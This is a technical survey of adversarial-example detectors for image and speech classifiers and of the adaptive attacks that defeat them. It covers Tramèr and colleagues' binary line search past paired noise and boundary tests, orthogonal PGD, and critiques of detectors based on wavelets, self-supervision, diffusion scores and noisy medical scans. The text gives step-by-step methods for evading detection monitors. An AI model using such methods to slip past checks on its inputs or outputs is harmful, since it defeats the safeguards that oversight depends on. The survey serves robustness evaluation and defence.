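The invented numbers below show the intended behaviour with thresholds of 0.5 for Δ and 20 for Kₜ.

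| Image | Δ | Kₜ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 0.1 | 6 | Accepted |
| Adversarial image just past the boundary | 1.3 | 3 | Rejected by the noise test |
| Adversarial image deep in the wrong class | 0.02 | 60 | Rejected by the boundary test |

The boundary test makes the detector slow. Checking an ordinary image took about 5 seconds. The untargeted count took nearly all of that time, and the noise test took less than a tenth of a second.

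### Why an attacker should find the tests hard to combine

A photograph of a truck can be represented as a point a short distance from a decision boundary, with the frog class on the other side. Only a few directions lead quickly to the boundary. Random noise moves the point almost entirely parallel to it, so the classifier still labels the noisy copies as trucks.

A static attack moves the image just across the boundary. If the frog region is only a thin pocket there, noise in most directions moves the image back out, and the noise test rejects it. The attacker can move the image deeper, to where the region is wide enough to contain the noisy copies. But then the boundary is far away in every direction, so PGD needs many steps to cross it and the boundary test rejects the image.

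Hu and colleagues looked for this pattern on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their first attack ignored noise. Δ stayed high throughout, and the noise test alone separated the adversarial images from the real ones. They then added Δ, averaged over random noise, to the attack's loss. To avoid the overconfidence that had exposed attacks on the log-odds test, they aimed for the original photograph's probabilities with the true and target classes swapped, rather than pushing the target class towards certainty.

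After about 100 steps of this attack, Δ fell into its range for real photographs and then below it. At almost the same point, Kₜ began to rise above its range for real photographs. By step 400, the 30th to 70th percentile ranges of Kₜ for real and adversarial images hardly overlapped. Tramèr and colleagues noted that the boundary test would have stopped an attack that had broken an earlier defence based on noise alone.

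### Why natural photographs pass both

It may seem odd that a photograph can be close to a boundary and still resist noise. In a space with many dimensions, this is normal. If the boundary is flat and lies at an L2 distance r from the image, noise changes the label with probability

Φ( −r / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ at 0.1 and r at 0.3, the label changes about 0.13 per cent of the time. Yet on a typical ImageNet input, which has about 150,000 colour values, noise of this strength has a total length of nearly 40. The photograph withstands random changes more than a hundred times as long as the shortest change that would alter its label.

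Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of this for curved boundaries. If the curvature is small enough, a change in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change to alter the predicted class, where d is the number of values in the image. For ImageNet, √d is about 400. They also took two-dimensional slices through real networks and found that the boundaries were nearly flat, except where the boundaries of two classes met.

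Hu and colleagues based their claim that photographs lie close to a decision boundary on theory such as *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018). That paper puts an upper bound on the robustness of every classifier, but assumes that a smooth generative model produced the data. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper, *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, asked whether closeness to the boundary really held for every kind of classifier. Even if it does, PGD may not be able to find a short path to the boundary in a few steps.

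The reviewer had grounds for doubt on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues wrote that it violates both of their assumptions, because their CIFAR-10 network tolerated much less noise and the dataset's smaller images lie comparatively farther from the decision boundary. They advised using the detector only where both assumptions hold.

### Whether the conflict is real

An adversarial image could pass both tests for the same reason photographs do, which is that the boundary is flat. Reflecting the truck photograph, which is 0.3 from the boundary, to the other side produces an image that the network labels a frog. This image is also 0.3 from the boundary, and noise with σ at 0.1 changes its label 0.13 per cent of the time, as it does for the original. Neither test can therefore distinguish the two images, and the L2 distortion is only 0.6.

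The two tests would really conflict only if the wrong-class regions near photographs had a very different shape, such as narrow spikes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that a flat boundary describes real networks fairly well. For each test image, they measured the noise level at which 1 per cent of noisy copies were misclassified, calculated how far away a flat boundary would be to produce that error rate, and compared that distance with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. The two distances were close for most images in several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. In one CIFAR-10 example, the predicted distance was 0.081 and PGD found an error at 0.159. In an ImageNet example, the predicted distance was 0.246 and PGD found an error at 0.189.

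These measurements start from correctly classified photographs, so they describe the adversarial side of the boundary only indirectly. A theorem that Ford and colleagues used for another purpose, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, applies on either side and to regions of any shape. Suppose noise removes an image's label with probability μ, where μ is below one half. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within

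−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

of a point with a different label. With σ at 0.1 and μ at 1 per cent, that distance is 0.23. An adversarial image that keeps its label under 99 per cent of noise draws must therefore have noisy copies very near a boundary. The theorem concerns the noisy copies and true distances, not the image itself and PGD steps, so it does not guarantee that the image passes the boundary test. But it does rule out the idea that stability under noise in itself requires great distance from a boundary.

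According to the conflict argument, an attacker can fail by stopping too early or going too far, but the argument does not rule out an acceptable depth in between. Hu and colleagues' plots are evidence that one attack, which kept lowering Δ, went too far. Roth and colleagues' PGD images were only slightly farther from the nearest boundary than natural images, which had already suggested that the difference in distance need not be large.

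### Results against static attacks

Hu and colleagues tested two static attacks on the ImageNet network, one with the cross-entropy loss that PGD usually uses and the other with the margin loss from the C&W attack. Both kept the perturbation within an L∞ budget.

| Budget | Loss | Feature squeezing, 5% false positives | Paired tests, 5% false positives | Paired tests, 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
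| 0.03 | Cross-entropy | 66.9% | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| 0.03 | Margin | 30.4% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | Cross-entropy | 57.2% | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| 0.1 | Margin | 1.4% | 57.0% | 67.8% |

The smaller budget is close to the usual 8 brightness steps. The larger one allows about 25, which often leaves visible distortion.

### The designers' adaptive attack

For the adaptive tests, Hu and colleagues combined four terms into one loss, which the attack minimised:

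L = λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄.

- L₁ is low when the network assigns the target label.
- L₂ is the average of Δ over random noise, so lowering it helps the image pass the noise test.
- L₃ simulates one gradient step towards a randomly chosen other class, and is low if that step reaches the class. Lowering it should reduce Kₜ.
- L₄ simulates one step away from the target class, and is low if that step removes the target label. Lowering it should reduce Kᵤ.

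Hu and colleagues set the weight λ to 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10 so that L₁ would dominate and nearly every attack would fool the classifier. They gave the attacker the larger budget of 0.1. They tried cross-entropy and margin losses at three learning rates each and took the lowest of the six detection rates.

| Dataset and network | Paired tests, 20% false positives | Paired tests, 10% false positives | Feature squeezing, 10% false positives |
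|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 49.0% | 26.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 46.8% | 19.9% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 37.4% | 18.7% | 0.8% |

The detector did better than feature squeezing and the detector based on dropout and density, which caught as few as 0.9 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10. But it still rejected one ordinary image in ten and missed about three-quarters of attacks, which is too many errors for practical use. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that its false positive rate was still high, and claimed only that it made attacks harder.

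Their more interesting claim was that the tests are "mutually exclusive". The results for each test alone seemed to support this. The table shows the cross-entropy attack on the ResNet-101, at a false positive rate of 20 per cent in every column.

| Learning rate of the attack | Noise test | Boundary test, targeted | Boundary test, untargeted | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
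| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |

As the learning rate rose, the attack got better at passing the noise test and worse at passing the targeted boundary test. The untargeted count did not help here, though Hu and colleagues found it crucial against untargeted attacks.

Hu and colleagues also tracked the four terms during the attack. L₁ fell steadily and L₂ ended about where it had started, but L₃ never became low enough. They attributed this to an inherent conflict between the tests. They tried several variations, including a smaller budget and untargeted attacks, but none lowered the worst-case detection rate. They therefore suggested that their attack might be the best possible gradient-based attack.

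### What was wrong with the combined loss

When a loss term stops falling, there may be no better image, or the search may be failing to find one. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the search was failing. Balancing even two terms is difficult, as Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout had shown, and this loss had four, of which only L₁ had an adjustable weight. They expected L₁ to dominate and the other terms to have little effect on the final image.

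The loss also doesn't match the detector's test. The detector requires each measurement to fall below a threshold, but the attack minimizes their total. Suppose two terms must each be below 0.4. An image that scores 0.3 on both passes with a total of 0.6. An image that scores 0.05 and 0.5 fails, even though its total is lower, at 0.55. L₃ is also stricter than the test it represents. It is designed to find an image from which a single step reaches any of the other 999 ImageNet classes, while the detector allows several steps towards one class.

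Tramèr and colleagues also noticed an unusually large gap between two attacks in the static results. With a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a budget of 0.1, the cross-entropy attack evaded the detector 8.5 per cent of the time and the margin attack 32 per cent. The choice between these losses normally changes the result by a few percentage points at most, so they read the code.

It contained a custom version of PGD that did not take the sign of the gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy can be as large as 1 when the network is uncertain and 0.00001 or less when it is confident, so an attack that uses the raw gradient may almost stop moving. The margin loss has a much steadier gradient. Hu and colleagues told them the omission was intentional. Hu and colleagues' paper says the attacks used Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps, so the missing sign may not explain the whole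 gap.

The detector computed Kₜ and Kᵤ with the same unsigned steps, so it measured distance to the boundary poorly. Tramèr and colleagues thought it would probably have worked better with the standard version.

They also criticised how the attack used BPDA for L₃ and L₄, and warned that BPDA cannot compensate for a loss that is far from differentiable. The use of BPDA was probably not the main problem. A NeurIPS reviewer had pointed out that both terms can be differentiated exactly by computing gradients of gradients, and Hu and colleagues tried it. Using exact gradients for the same loss did not help the attack. It took 31 seconds per image instead of 14, and the lowest detection rate was 53.6 per cent, compared with 49.0 per cent for BPDA.

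### Finding an image that passes both tests

Tramèr and colleagues dropped the combined loss. The defence depends on there being no adversarial image that is both stable under noise and close to the boundary, so they looked for one directly, in four steps:

1. Run 100 steps of standard PGD, with the sign, to get an adversarial image x′ that the network labels wrongly with high confidence. It is stable under noise but too far from the boundary.
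2. Draw a straight line from the original image x to x′. A point on it is x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x, with α between 0 and 1.
3. Run the detector's own tests on the midpoint. If the image there is stable but too far from the boundary, search the half nearer the original. If it is close to the boundary but unstable, search the half nearer x′. Repeat until an image passes both tests.
4. If an image fails both tests, generate a new x′ at random and start again.

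(The update rules printed in the paper appear to reverse the two directions in the third step.) The search must also check that the label is still wrong, because the original photograph passes both tests too.

For example, the image at α = 0.5 might be stable but need too many steps, and the one at 0.25 might be close but unstable. The search then tries 0.375, and if that image passes both tests, the attack is complete. Every image on the line stays within the budget, since its distortion is α times that of x′. If x′ is at the limit of 0.1, the final image changes no colour value by more than 0.0375.

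An earlier version tested 1,000 values of α. This took several minutes per image because each test ran PGD inside the detector. It also sometimes missed a solution that lay between two of the values. The binary search fixed both problems.

PGD now only has to fool the classifier, and the search adjusts a single number. The attack passes no gradient through the detector and has no weights to balance. A reviewer had asked Hu and colleagues what would stop an attacker from using the detector as a black box and generating images until one passed, and the search along the line does this efficiently.

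Under the original paper's threat model, the attack reduced accuracy to 0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and below 1 per cent on ImageNet, with a detection rate of 0 per cent on both. Nearly every photograph therefore had an adversarial version that passed both tests. The designers' own attack had produced a trade-off between the tests because it was bad at finding such images.

Roth and colleagues' evaluation failed because it used an attack designed for another detector. Hu and colleagues wrote a new attack for their own detector, with a loss term for each test, and tried variations of it. When the attack failed, they still wrongly attributed the failure to a property of images rather than to poor optimisation. Even when an attack includes the whole detector, its failure supports a claim of robustness only if there is also evidence that the attack works.

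### How a weak attack can be caught

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed measurements for detecting when an attack has failed, and used this defence as one of their examples. They included only one of its tests, so their results can't show whether the tests conflict, but they do show how much the missing sign could matter. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 0.031.

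With raw gradients and 50 steps, PGD left the defence with 77 per cent accuracy. That figure was suspect because the loss was still falling at the end for 74 per cent of the images, and the attack failed on 8 out of 10 images even with no limit on distortion. When PGD went back to using the sign of the gradient and ran for 100 steps, accuracy dropped to 1 per cent. A standard automated attack that chooses its own step sizes still depended on the choice of loss, cutting accuracy to 3 per cent with cross-entropy but only to 68 per cent with a loss based on differences between logits.

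A more demanding check gives the attack a problem with a known solution. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) keep all of a network except its last layer. For each image, they train a new last layer to separate slightly altered copies from copies at the limit of the allowed perturbation. Each copy at the limit is then an adversarial example by construction, and an attack that often fails to find one is too weak to show that the original network is robust. To pass, an attack must succeed in at least 95 per cent of cases.

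A detector needs two versions of the check. In the regular version, Zimmermann and colleagues plant only examples that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version if the detector rejects very little. They therefore add an inverted version, in which they plant examples that the detector normally rejects, and the attack has to find an image that the detector rejects. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

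The check flagged the original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences, including all three detectors in the set, one of which was the log-odds test. Another detector had a reported accuracy of 99 per cent under attack, but the attack used scored 26 per cent on the regular version of the check and 63 per cent on the inverted version. A new attack by Zimmermann and colleagues scored 99 per cent and reduced the detector's accuracy to below 12 per cent.

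They did not test the attack that Hu and colleagues had used. Even if that attack had passed the check, it might still have been too weak against the real network, which may be harder to attack than the modified one. The check also missed a case in which a sound attack was aimed at the wrong label.

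## Detectors since 2021 that use transformed or noisy copies

The paired tests took both of their measurements from the classifier under attack. Many later detectors add a second network, so that an attacker has to mislead two models at once. They also compare more than class probabilities. *AEGIS* (2026) briefly reviews recent attempts to withstand adaptive attacks, including frequency-domain transforms, random ensembles and differences between internal features.

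*Detecting Adversarial Examples Through Image Transformation* (Tian et al., 2018) describes an early detector that rotated and shifted each image and checked whether the classifier's output changed. It caught nearly 99 per cent of static attacks. Like later detectors, it did worse against an attacker with full access, catching around 70 per cent with transformations chosen at random.

### A second classifier trained on wavelets

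Feature squeezing gives the classifier a coarser copy of a kind it never saw in training, so the labels of some ordinary photographs change too. Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2021, a different team from the one of 2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, instead trained a second classifier for the altered copies. This "dual" classifier has the same structure as the original, plus a first layer that applies a weighted wavelet transform, which separates an image into coarse shapes and successively finer detail. Because it learned from images in this form, it should usually agree with the original on ordinary photographs.

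If F(x) and G(x) are the predictions of the original and dual classifiers, the detector works from their difference for each class:

S(x) = F(x) − G(x).

With three classes, the original might output (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) for an ordinary image of a truck and the dual (0.92, 0.05, 0.03), so no entry of S exceeds 0.03 in size. For an adversarial image of a truck, they might output (0.10, 0.88, 0.02) and (0.75, 0.20, 0.05), so the first two entries of S are −0.65 and 0.68. A trained detector turns S into a score and rejects the image if the score is too high.

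Tian, Zhou and colleagues argued that adversarial examples tend to lie near strongly curved parts of the decision boundary. Retraining on wavelet-transformed images moves those parts, which changes the label of an adversarial example but not that of an ordinary image. Work by Ford and colleagues casts some doubt on the premise, since they found that a flat boundary describes real networks fairly well. Still, the detector achieved an AUC of at least 95 per cent against every attack in its designers' tests. Their own white-box attack was weak because it minimised the sum of two losses.

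### Why adding two losses wastes steps

Bryniarski and colleagues defeated the detector, along with three others, using orthogonal projected gradient descent, which they presented at ICLR in 2022. The method avoids wasting perturbation, as an attack can when it minimises a weighted sum L + λg, where L is the classifier's loss for the target label and the detector accepts an image when g is below 0. If the network still labels the image a truck but g has already fallen to −2, lowering g to −3 gains the attacker nothing. It still reduces the sum as much as lowering L by λ would, and if g has the steeper gradient, most of the next step goes to lowering g.

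Selective gradient descent, the simpler of the two attacks, uses each step either to get the label the attacker wants or to lower the detector's score, so the relative size of the two gradients no longer matters. But the gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so a step that gets the wanted label can raise the detector's score, and the next step, which lowers the score, can change the label back.

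The orthogonal version removes the part of each step that affects the other objective. Write a for the gradient of L and b for the gradient of g. While the label is still wrong for the attacker, the attack moves against

u = a − ( a·b / b·b ) b.

This vector is at right angles to b, so a small step along it leaves g almost unchanged. Once the image has the target label, a and b swap roles.

An invented two-pixel image shows the effect. Let a = (4, 2) and b = (−2, 1), so that a·b = −6 and b·b = 5. Then u = (4, 2) + 1.2 × (−2, 1) = (1.6, 3.2).

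| Step of 0.1 against | Change in classifier's loss L | Change in detector's score g |
|---|---|---|
| a | −2.00 | +0.60 |
| u | −1.28 | 0 |

The attack makes about a third less progress on the label but loses none of its progress against the detector. In this example u is also the gradient of L + 1.2g, so projection amounts to choosing a new λ at every step to keep g constant. These figures are first-order approximations. The real surfaces are curved, so g can change over a long step.

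Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the detector using its designers' code and trained models. They chose a random wrong class as the target for each image and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier assigned that class and the detector accepted the image.

| Attack | L∞ budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 0.01, 50% false positives | Budget 0.031, 5% false positives | Budget 0.031, 50% false positives |
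|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' evaluation | At most 9% | – | – | – |
| Selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |

The budget of 0.01 allows changes of only 2 or 3 brightness steps. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, optimizing for one condition at a time was enough, and projection added 2 points. Projection mattered when the detector was strict enough to reject half of all ordinary images, because the attack then had little room to satisfy both conditions.

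Projection does not always make the attack stronger. Against a detector that reads the network's inner activations, with the smaller perturbation budget and a 5 per cent false positive rate, the selective attack succeeded 83 per cent of the time and the orthogonal attack 37 per cent. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method to new detectors without first checking that it suits them. Still, designers of later detectors can test them with a ready-made adaptive attack, which was not available to the designers of feature squeezing and the log-odds test.

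### Fifty altered copies in a self-supervised model

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, ran that attack on their own detector, BEYOND. (They are not the team that attacked feature squeezing in 2017.) They trained their second network by self-supervision, without labels, to give similar features to an image and to altered versions of it. They then froze those features and trained a small classifier on top of them.

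The detector makes 50 copies of an image by flipping, cropping, shifting colours and converting to grey. It keeps two counts:

- *Label agreement* is the number of copies to which the self-supervised model gives the same label as the main classifier gives the image.
- *Feature similarity* is the number of copies whose features point in nearly the same direction as those of the image, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

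It rejects the image if either count is too low. (The algorithm printed in the paper counts the dissimilar copies instead, which would reverse the second test.) For an ordinary image of a truck, the self-supervised model might label 47 copies "truck". If an attacker makes the main classifier label the image "frog", the self-supervised model may still label 44 copies "truck", so at most 6 copies can match the main classifier's label.

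He, Yang and colleagues set the thresholds using only ordinary images. They also fixed the random seed, so the detector always makes the same 50 alterations and does not benefit from an attacker being unable to predict them.

On CIFAR-10 the detector reached AUCs of about 99 per cent against static attacks. Its detection rates at a stated false positive rate are less impressive, as the table shows for an L∞ budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks, one of them black-box.

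| Static attack | CIFAR-10, 5% false positives | CIFAR-10, 3% | ImageNet, 5% | ImageNet, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.2% | 76.4% | 61.1% | 51.7% |
| PGD | 82.8% | 69.5% | 89.8% | 82.2% |
| C&W | 91.5% | 85.3% | 76.7% | 68.5% |
| AutoAttack | 93.4% | 88.3% | 84.3% | 72.1% |

Reducing the false positive rate from 5 to 3 per cent lowered the detection rate for PGD on CIFAR-10 by 13 percentage points. At 1 per cent the loss would be larger. ImageNet poses an extra difficulty because the self-supervised model labels only 68.3 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, while the main classifier labels 80.9 per cent correctly. The two must disagree on at least one photograph in eight, so a test that compares their labels has to tolerate many disagreements to keep false alarms low.

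The choice of alterations also affects how well a detector works. He, Yang and colleagues derived a condition under which an alteration should weaken a perturbation, and tested it on 1,000 PGD examples. Rotation met the condition 99.9 per cent of the time and colour changes 99.0 per cent, but horizontal flips met it only 25.9 per cent of the time. A detector that used resizing, rotation and colour changes had an average AUC of 97.1 per cent, compared with 92.6 per cent for one that used flips, crops and greyscale copies.

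#### Another claim that two tests conflict

For their first adaptive attack, He, Yang and colleagues minimised

L(x′, t) + A(x′) − α · R(x′).

L is the main classifier's loss for the target label. A is the self-supervised model's average loss for the same label over the copies, and R is the average similarity between the copies' features and those of x′. With α at 0, the attack ignored similarity, and the detector kept an AUC of 82.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. With α at 1, the most effective setting, the AUC fell to 63.9 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it fell only to 88.5 per cent.

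He, Yang and colleagues attribute the detector's strength to a conflict between its tests. They say an attacker needs a large perturbation to change the labels of all the copies but a small one to keep the features similar. Both tests use the same underlying network, so the two gradients partly cancel. Their plots show this cancellation, mainly at small perturbation budgets.

The derivation behind this claim does not match the detector. It treats the second goal as keeping each copy's features close to those of the *original* photograph, which would indeed favour a small change. But the detector has no access to the original. It compares the copies of x′ with x′ itself. If J is the matrix of slopes that turns a small change δ in the image into a change in its features, and Wδ is the altered copy's version of δ, then to first order the perturbation adds

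J·Wδ − J·δ

to the difference between copy and image. This is zero whenever the perturbation moves the image and its copy by the same amount, however far that is. A real frog photograph is a long way from any truck in feature space and still close to its own copies. An attacker can aim for the same arrangement.

The attack is therefore limited by its budget, as the experiments confirm. When the detector used either test alone, an adaptive attack with a budget of 16/255 defeated it. Using both tests made the attack harder, but it still succeeded with budgets above 16/255. Tests with Orthogonal PGD give more precise results, and the table shows the share of these attacks on CIFAR-10 that the classifier and detector together withstood.

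| L∞ budget | False positive rate | Ordinary classifier, selective | Ordinary classifier, orthogonal | Adversarially trained, selective | Adversarially trained, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 79.6% | 88.4% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| 8/255 | 5% | 8.0% | 13.8% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 40.4% | 48.2% | 95.9% | 97.8% |

For perturbations of up to 0.01, this is a real improvement on the wavelet detector, which withstood 7 to 9 per cent of the same attacks. At the usual limit of 8/255, however, the selective attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time against the detector on an ordinary classifier in its designers' own tests.

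A better attack on this detector may be possible. Orthogonal PGD balances two objectives, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, but this detector contains two tests. If the attack adds both tests together in the detector's loss, as He, Yang and colleagues did in their first attack, it again wastes effort on a test it has already passed. An attack that always worked on a condition it had not yet met, whether fooling the classifier or passing one of the two tests, would be a more convincing evaluation.

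#### Whether adversarial training rescues the detector

The last two columns of the table show the strongest results against adaptive attacks so far for any detector in this family, and both pair the detector with an adversarially trained classifier. He, Yang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, which did not target the detector, on four such classifiers. The classifiers resisted 62 to 66 per cent of the attacks on their own and 81 to 84 per cent with the detector.

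These numbers are hard to reconcile with the table. An attacker who knows about the detector can still use the AutoAttack images, which would reduce the combination's accuracy to about 84 per cent. The adaptive attacks left it at 91.5 per cent or more, so they were weaker than an attack that ignored the detector. Some of the gap may arise because Bryniarski and colleagues' attack has to reach one randomly chosen class, while AutoAttack also includes attacks that accept any wrong label. Even so, 94.5 per cent is too high to be the accuracy against the best attack.

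The AutoAttack results also suggest that the detector catches a smaller share of attacks on a robust classifier than on an ordinary one. It stopped about half of the attacks that had beaten the adversarially trained classifiers, but caught 93 per cent of AutoAttack examples made for an ordinary classifier. Perhaps fooling a robust classifier requires changes to the image that also mislead the self-supervised model. Stopping half of these attacks is still a useful gain over adversarial training alone, provided that the gain holds under an attack aimed at the classifier and detector together.

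### Noisy copies and a diffusion model

*Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to judge whether an image and its noisy copies look natural. Its *expected perturbation score* does not use the classifier's prediction.

In this literature the "score" of an image is the gradient of the log probability density with respect to the image. It points in the direction in which the image would become more typical of natural images. Nobody can compute that density directly, but a diffusion model supplies an estimate, because the noise it would remove, with the sign reversed and suitably rescaled, approximates the score. Zhang and colleagues found that the score at the image alone carries too little information for reliable detection. They therefore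 average it over many perturbations:

E(x) = average over t of ∇ log pₜ(xₜ),

where xₜ is the image after noise of strength t and pₜ is the density of natural images with that much noise. The result is a list of numbers as long as the image itself.

To reduce it to one number, the detector measures how far E(x) lies from the same quantity for a set of natural images. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which relies on a similarity function k that equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones. For a single test image the basic formula is

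MMD² = 1 + (mean similarity among natural images) − 2 × (mean similarity of the test image to them).

If natural images have a mean similarity of 0.8 to one another, an ordinary test image with the same similarity to them gets 1 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0.2. An adversarial image with a similarity of 0.4 gets 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.0.

Zhang and colleagues reported better detection than earlier methods, and proved that, under their assumptions, this distance is larger between natural and adversarial images than among natural ones. Such a proof has to assume something about how adversarial images are distributed, and an adaptive attacker chooses that distribution. The attacker would add the distance to the loss and average its gradient over noise levels, as EOT does. This would take a lot of computation, because each gradient has to pass through a large diffusion model many times, but that does not make it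 impossible.

The size of E(x) may make this detector harder to fool. It has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image, while logit mimicry succeeded by matching only ten numbers. But the final distance is a single number, so the attacker doesn't have to match every entry. An image passes if its average similarity to natural images is high enough.

### Weak noise on medical scans

In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska returned to the simplest form of the idea, with one classifier and random noise. They applied it to medical images, where an attacker might want a tumour to pass as healthy tissue.

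They used chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia (5,856 images), brain MRI scans with and without tumours (7,023) and photographs of healthy and diseased retinas (3,200). For each dataset, they adapted three networks trained on ImageNet to choose between two classes. The network's output p(x) is a probability of disease. The detector adds Gaussian noise to a scan eight times, takes the median result and checks how far the output has moved towards the opposite class. They suggest a threshold of twice the standard deviation of the movement on ordinary scans. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 worked best overall, although the best value for individual networks ranged from 0.02 to 0.05.

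The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, with L∞ changes between 0.001 and 0.01 for the first three. The table gives the detection rate averaged over the four attacks, with the false positive rate in brackets.

| Network | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% (2.5%) | 97.9% (2.2%) | 93.0% (4.3%) |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% (3.7%) | 98.1% (1.8%) | 93.7% (4.4%) |
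| ViT-B16 | 92.2% (4.0%) | 94.1% (2.2%) | 89.0% (2.3%) |

Across all tests, the detector caught 94.8 per cent of attacks with 3.0 per cent false positives. Detection rates for single attacks ranged from 81.7 to 99.8 per cent. Malatyński and Jaworek-Jakowska chose the noise level for each network and dataset based on its results, which probably raises these rates a little. They also excluded attacks that failed to change the diagnosis, which is reasonable for measuring harm. Counting every scan, including those failures, lowered detection for the ResNet on chest X-rays to 86.1 per cent.

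How the attacks ended matters far more. Each iterative attack stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, so it produced barely adversarial images, which noise undoes most easily. Suppose an attack stops when p is 0.52, a log-odds of 0.08 in favour of the wrong class. If noise lowers the log-odds by 2, p falls to 0.13 and the detector flags the image. If the attacker instead continues until the log-odds reach 8, p is 0.9997, and even noise that halves the log-odds to 4 lowers p only to 0.98. The drop is small because the sigmoid function that produces p flattens near 1. Softmax similarly reduced large changes in the logits to small changes in the probabilities that feature squeezing compared.

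Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the detector's strengths, but they ran no attack that took the detector into account. They reason that noise destroys the information in the perturbation, and that an attack resistant to noise is hard to build. However, the perturbation is still present in the noisy scan. The noise moves the scan to a nearby point, where the perturbation may no longer be enough to fool the classifier. EOT has been a standard method for building noise-resistant attacks since 2017, and attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 defeated feature squeezing without EOT by using a larger confidence margin. Whether either method works within a budget of 0.01 on these scans is an open question that a short experiment could answer.

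They also considered using the network's output only when its confidence is high. For the ResNet on chest X-rays, this raised detection to 98.0 per cent and lowered false positives to 1.8 per cent, but it covered only 429 of the 624 test scans. They selected those scans by comparing the output with the true diagnosis, which a hospital would not have. A rule based on the output alone would also reject many of the attacked scans before any noise was added, because an attack that stops at the class boundary produces a low-confidence output. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the confidence check.

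At the average false positive rate, a hospital department that processes 1,000 genuine scans a day would have to review about 30 of them, even if nobody attacked it.

### Attacking the image again to recover its label

Detecting an attack on a two-class classifier also reveals the correct class, but with more classes, the correct one still has to be worked out. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign that has been tampered with. A self-driving car that only discards the image will not stop, and a car that stops at every suspicious sign may stop in the wrong place.

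Their method starts after another detector has flagged the image. It runs a gradient attack that lowers the network's confidence in the current label until the label changes, then takes the new label as the one the image had before it was attacked. It needs no training and no limit on the number of steps. If the first attack pushed a stop sign just over the boundary into "speed limit", the smallest change that moves it out of that class probably returns it to "stop sign".

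The shortest path out of the wrong class may not lead back to the original class if the image lies deep in the wrong class, or if the attacker chose a class to which the network had assigned a very low probability. Morimoto and colleagues list both cases as difficulties, along with black-box attacks that end far from the boundary. They report stable results across up to seven attacks on images and speech.

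Other researchers have used the same fragility for detection. As Morimoto and colleagues describe it, the detector in *Attack as Defense* attacks each input again and counts the steps needed to change its label. It relies on adversarial examples needing fewer steps than ordinary images. Hu and colleagues' boundary test also counted steps, but rejected images that needed too *many*. The first rule suits attacks that stop at the boundary, and the second suits attacks that go far beyond it. Tramèr and colleagues' search along a line had already found images between those extremes, and an image that passes the detector never reaches the step that would correct its label.

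## The same idea for speech and for language-model prompts

A speech recogniser outputs a sentence instead of a single label, but a detector can test it in the same way. The detector compares the transcripts of a recording and an altered copy, and flags the recording if they differ too much. Adaptive attacks defeated the simplest alterations, as they had for images, but other alterations forced the attacker to add noise that a listener would probably hear.

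### Making a recogniser transcribe a chosen phrase

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, each between −32,768 and 32,767. Most of the experiments below used DeepSpeech, a neural network that divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame i it computes a probability Fᵢ(x)[s] for every symbol s, where the symbols are the letters, the space and a "blank". To turn a sequence of symbols into text, it merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so c-c-a-blank-t and c-a-a-t-t both become "cat". The probability of a phrase p is the sum over all the sequences π that reduce to it:

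Pr(p | x) = Σ_π Πᵢ Fᵢ(x)[πᵢ].

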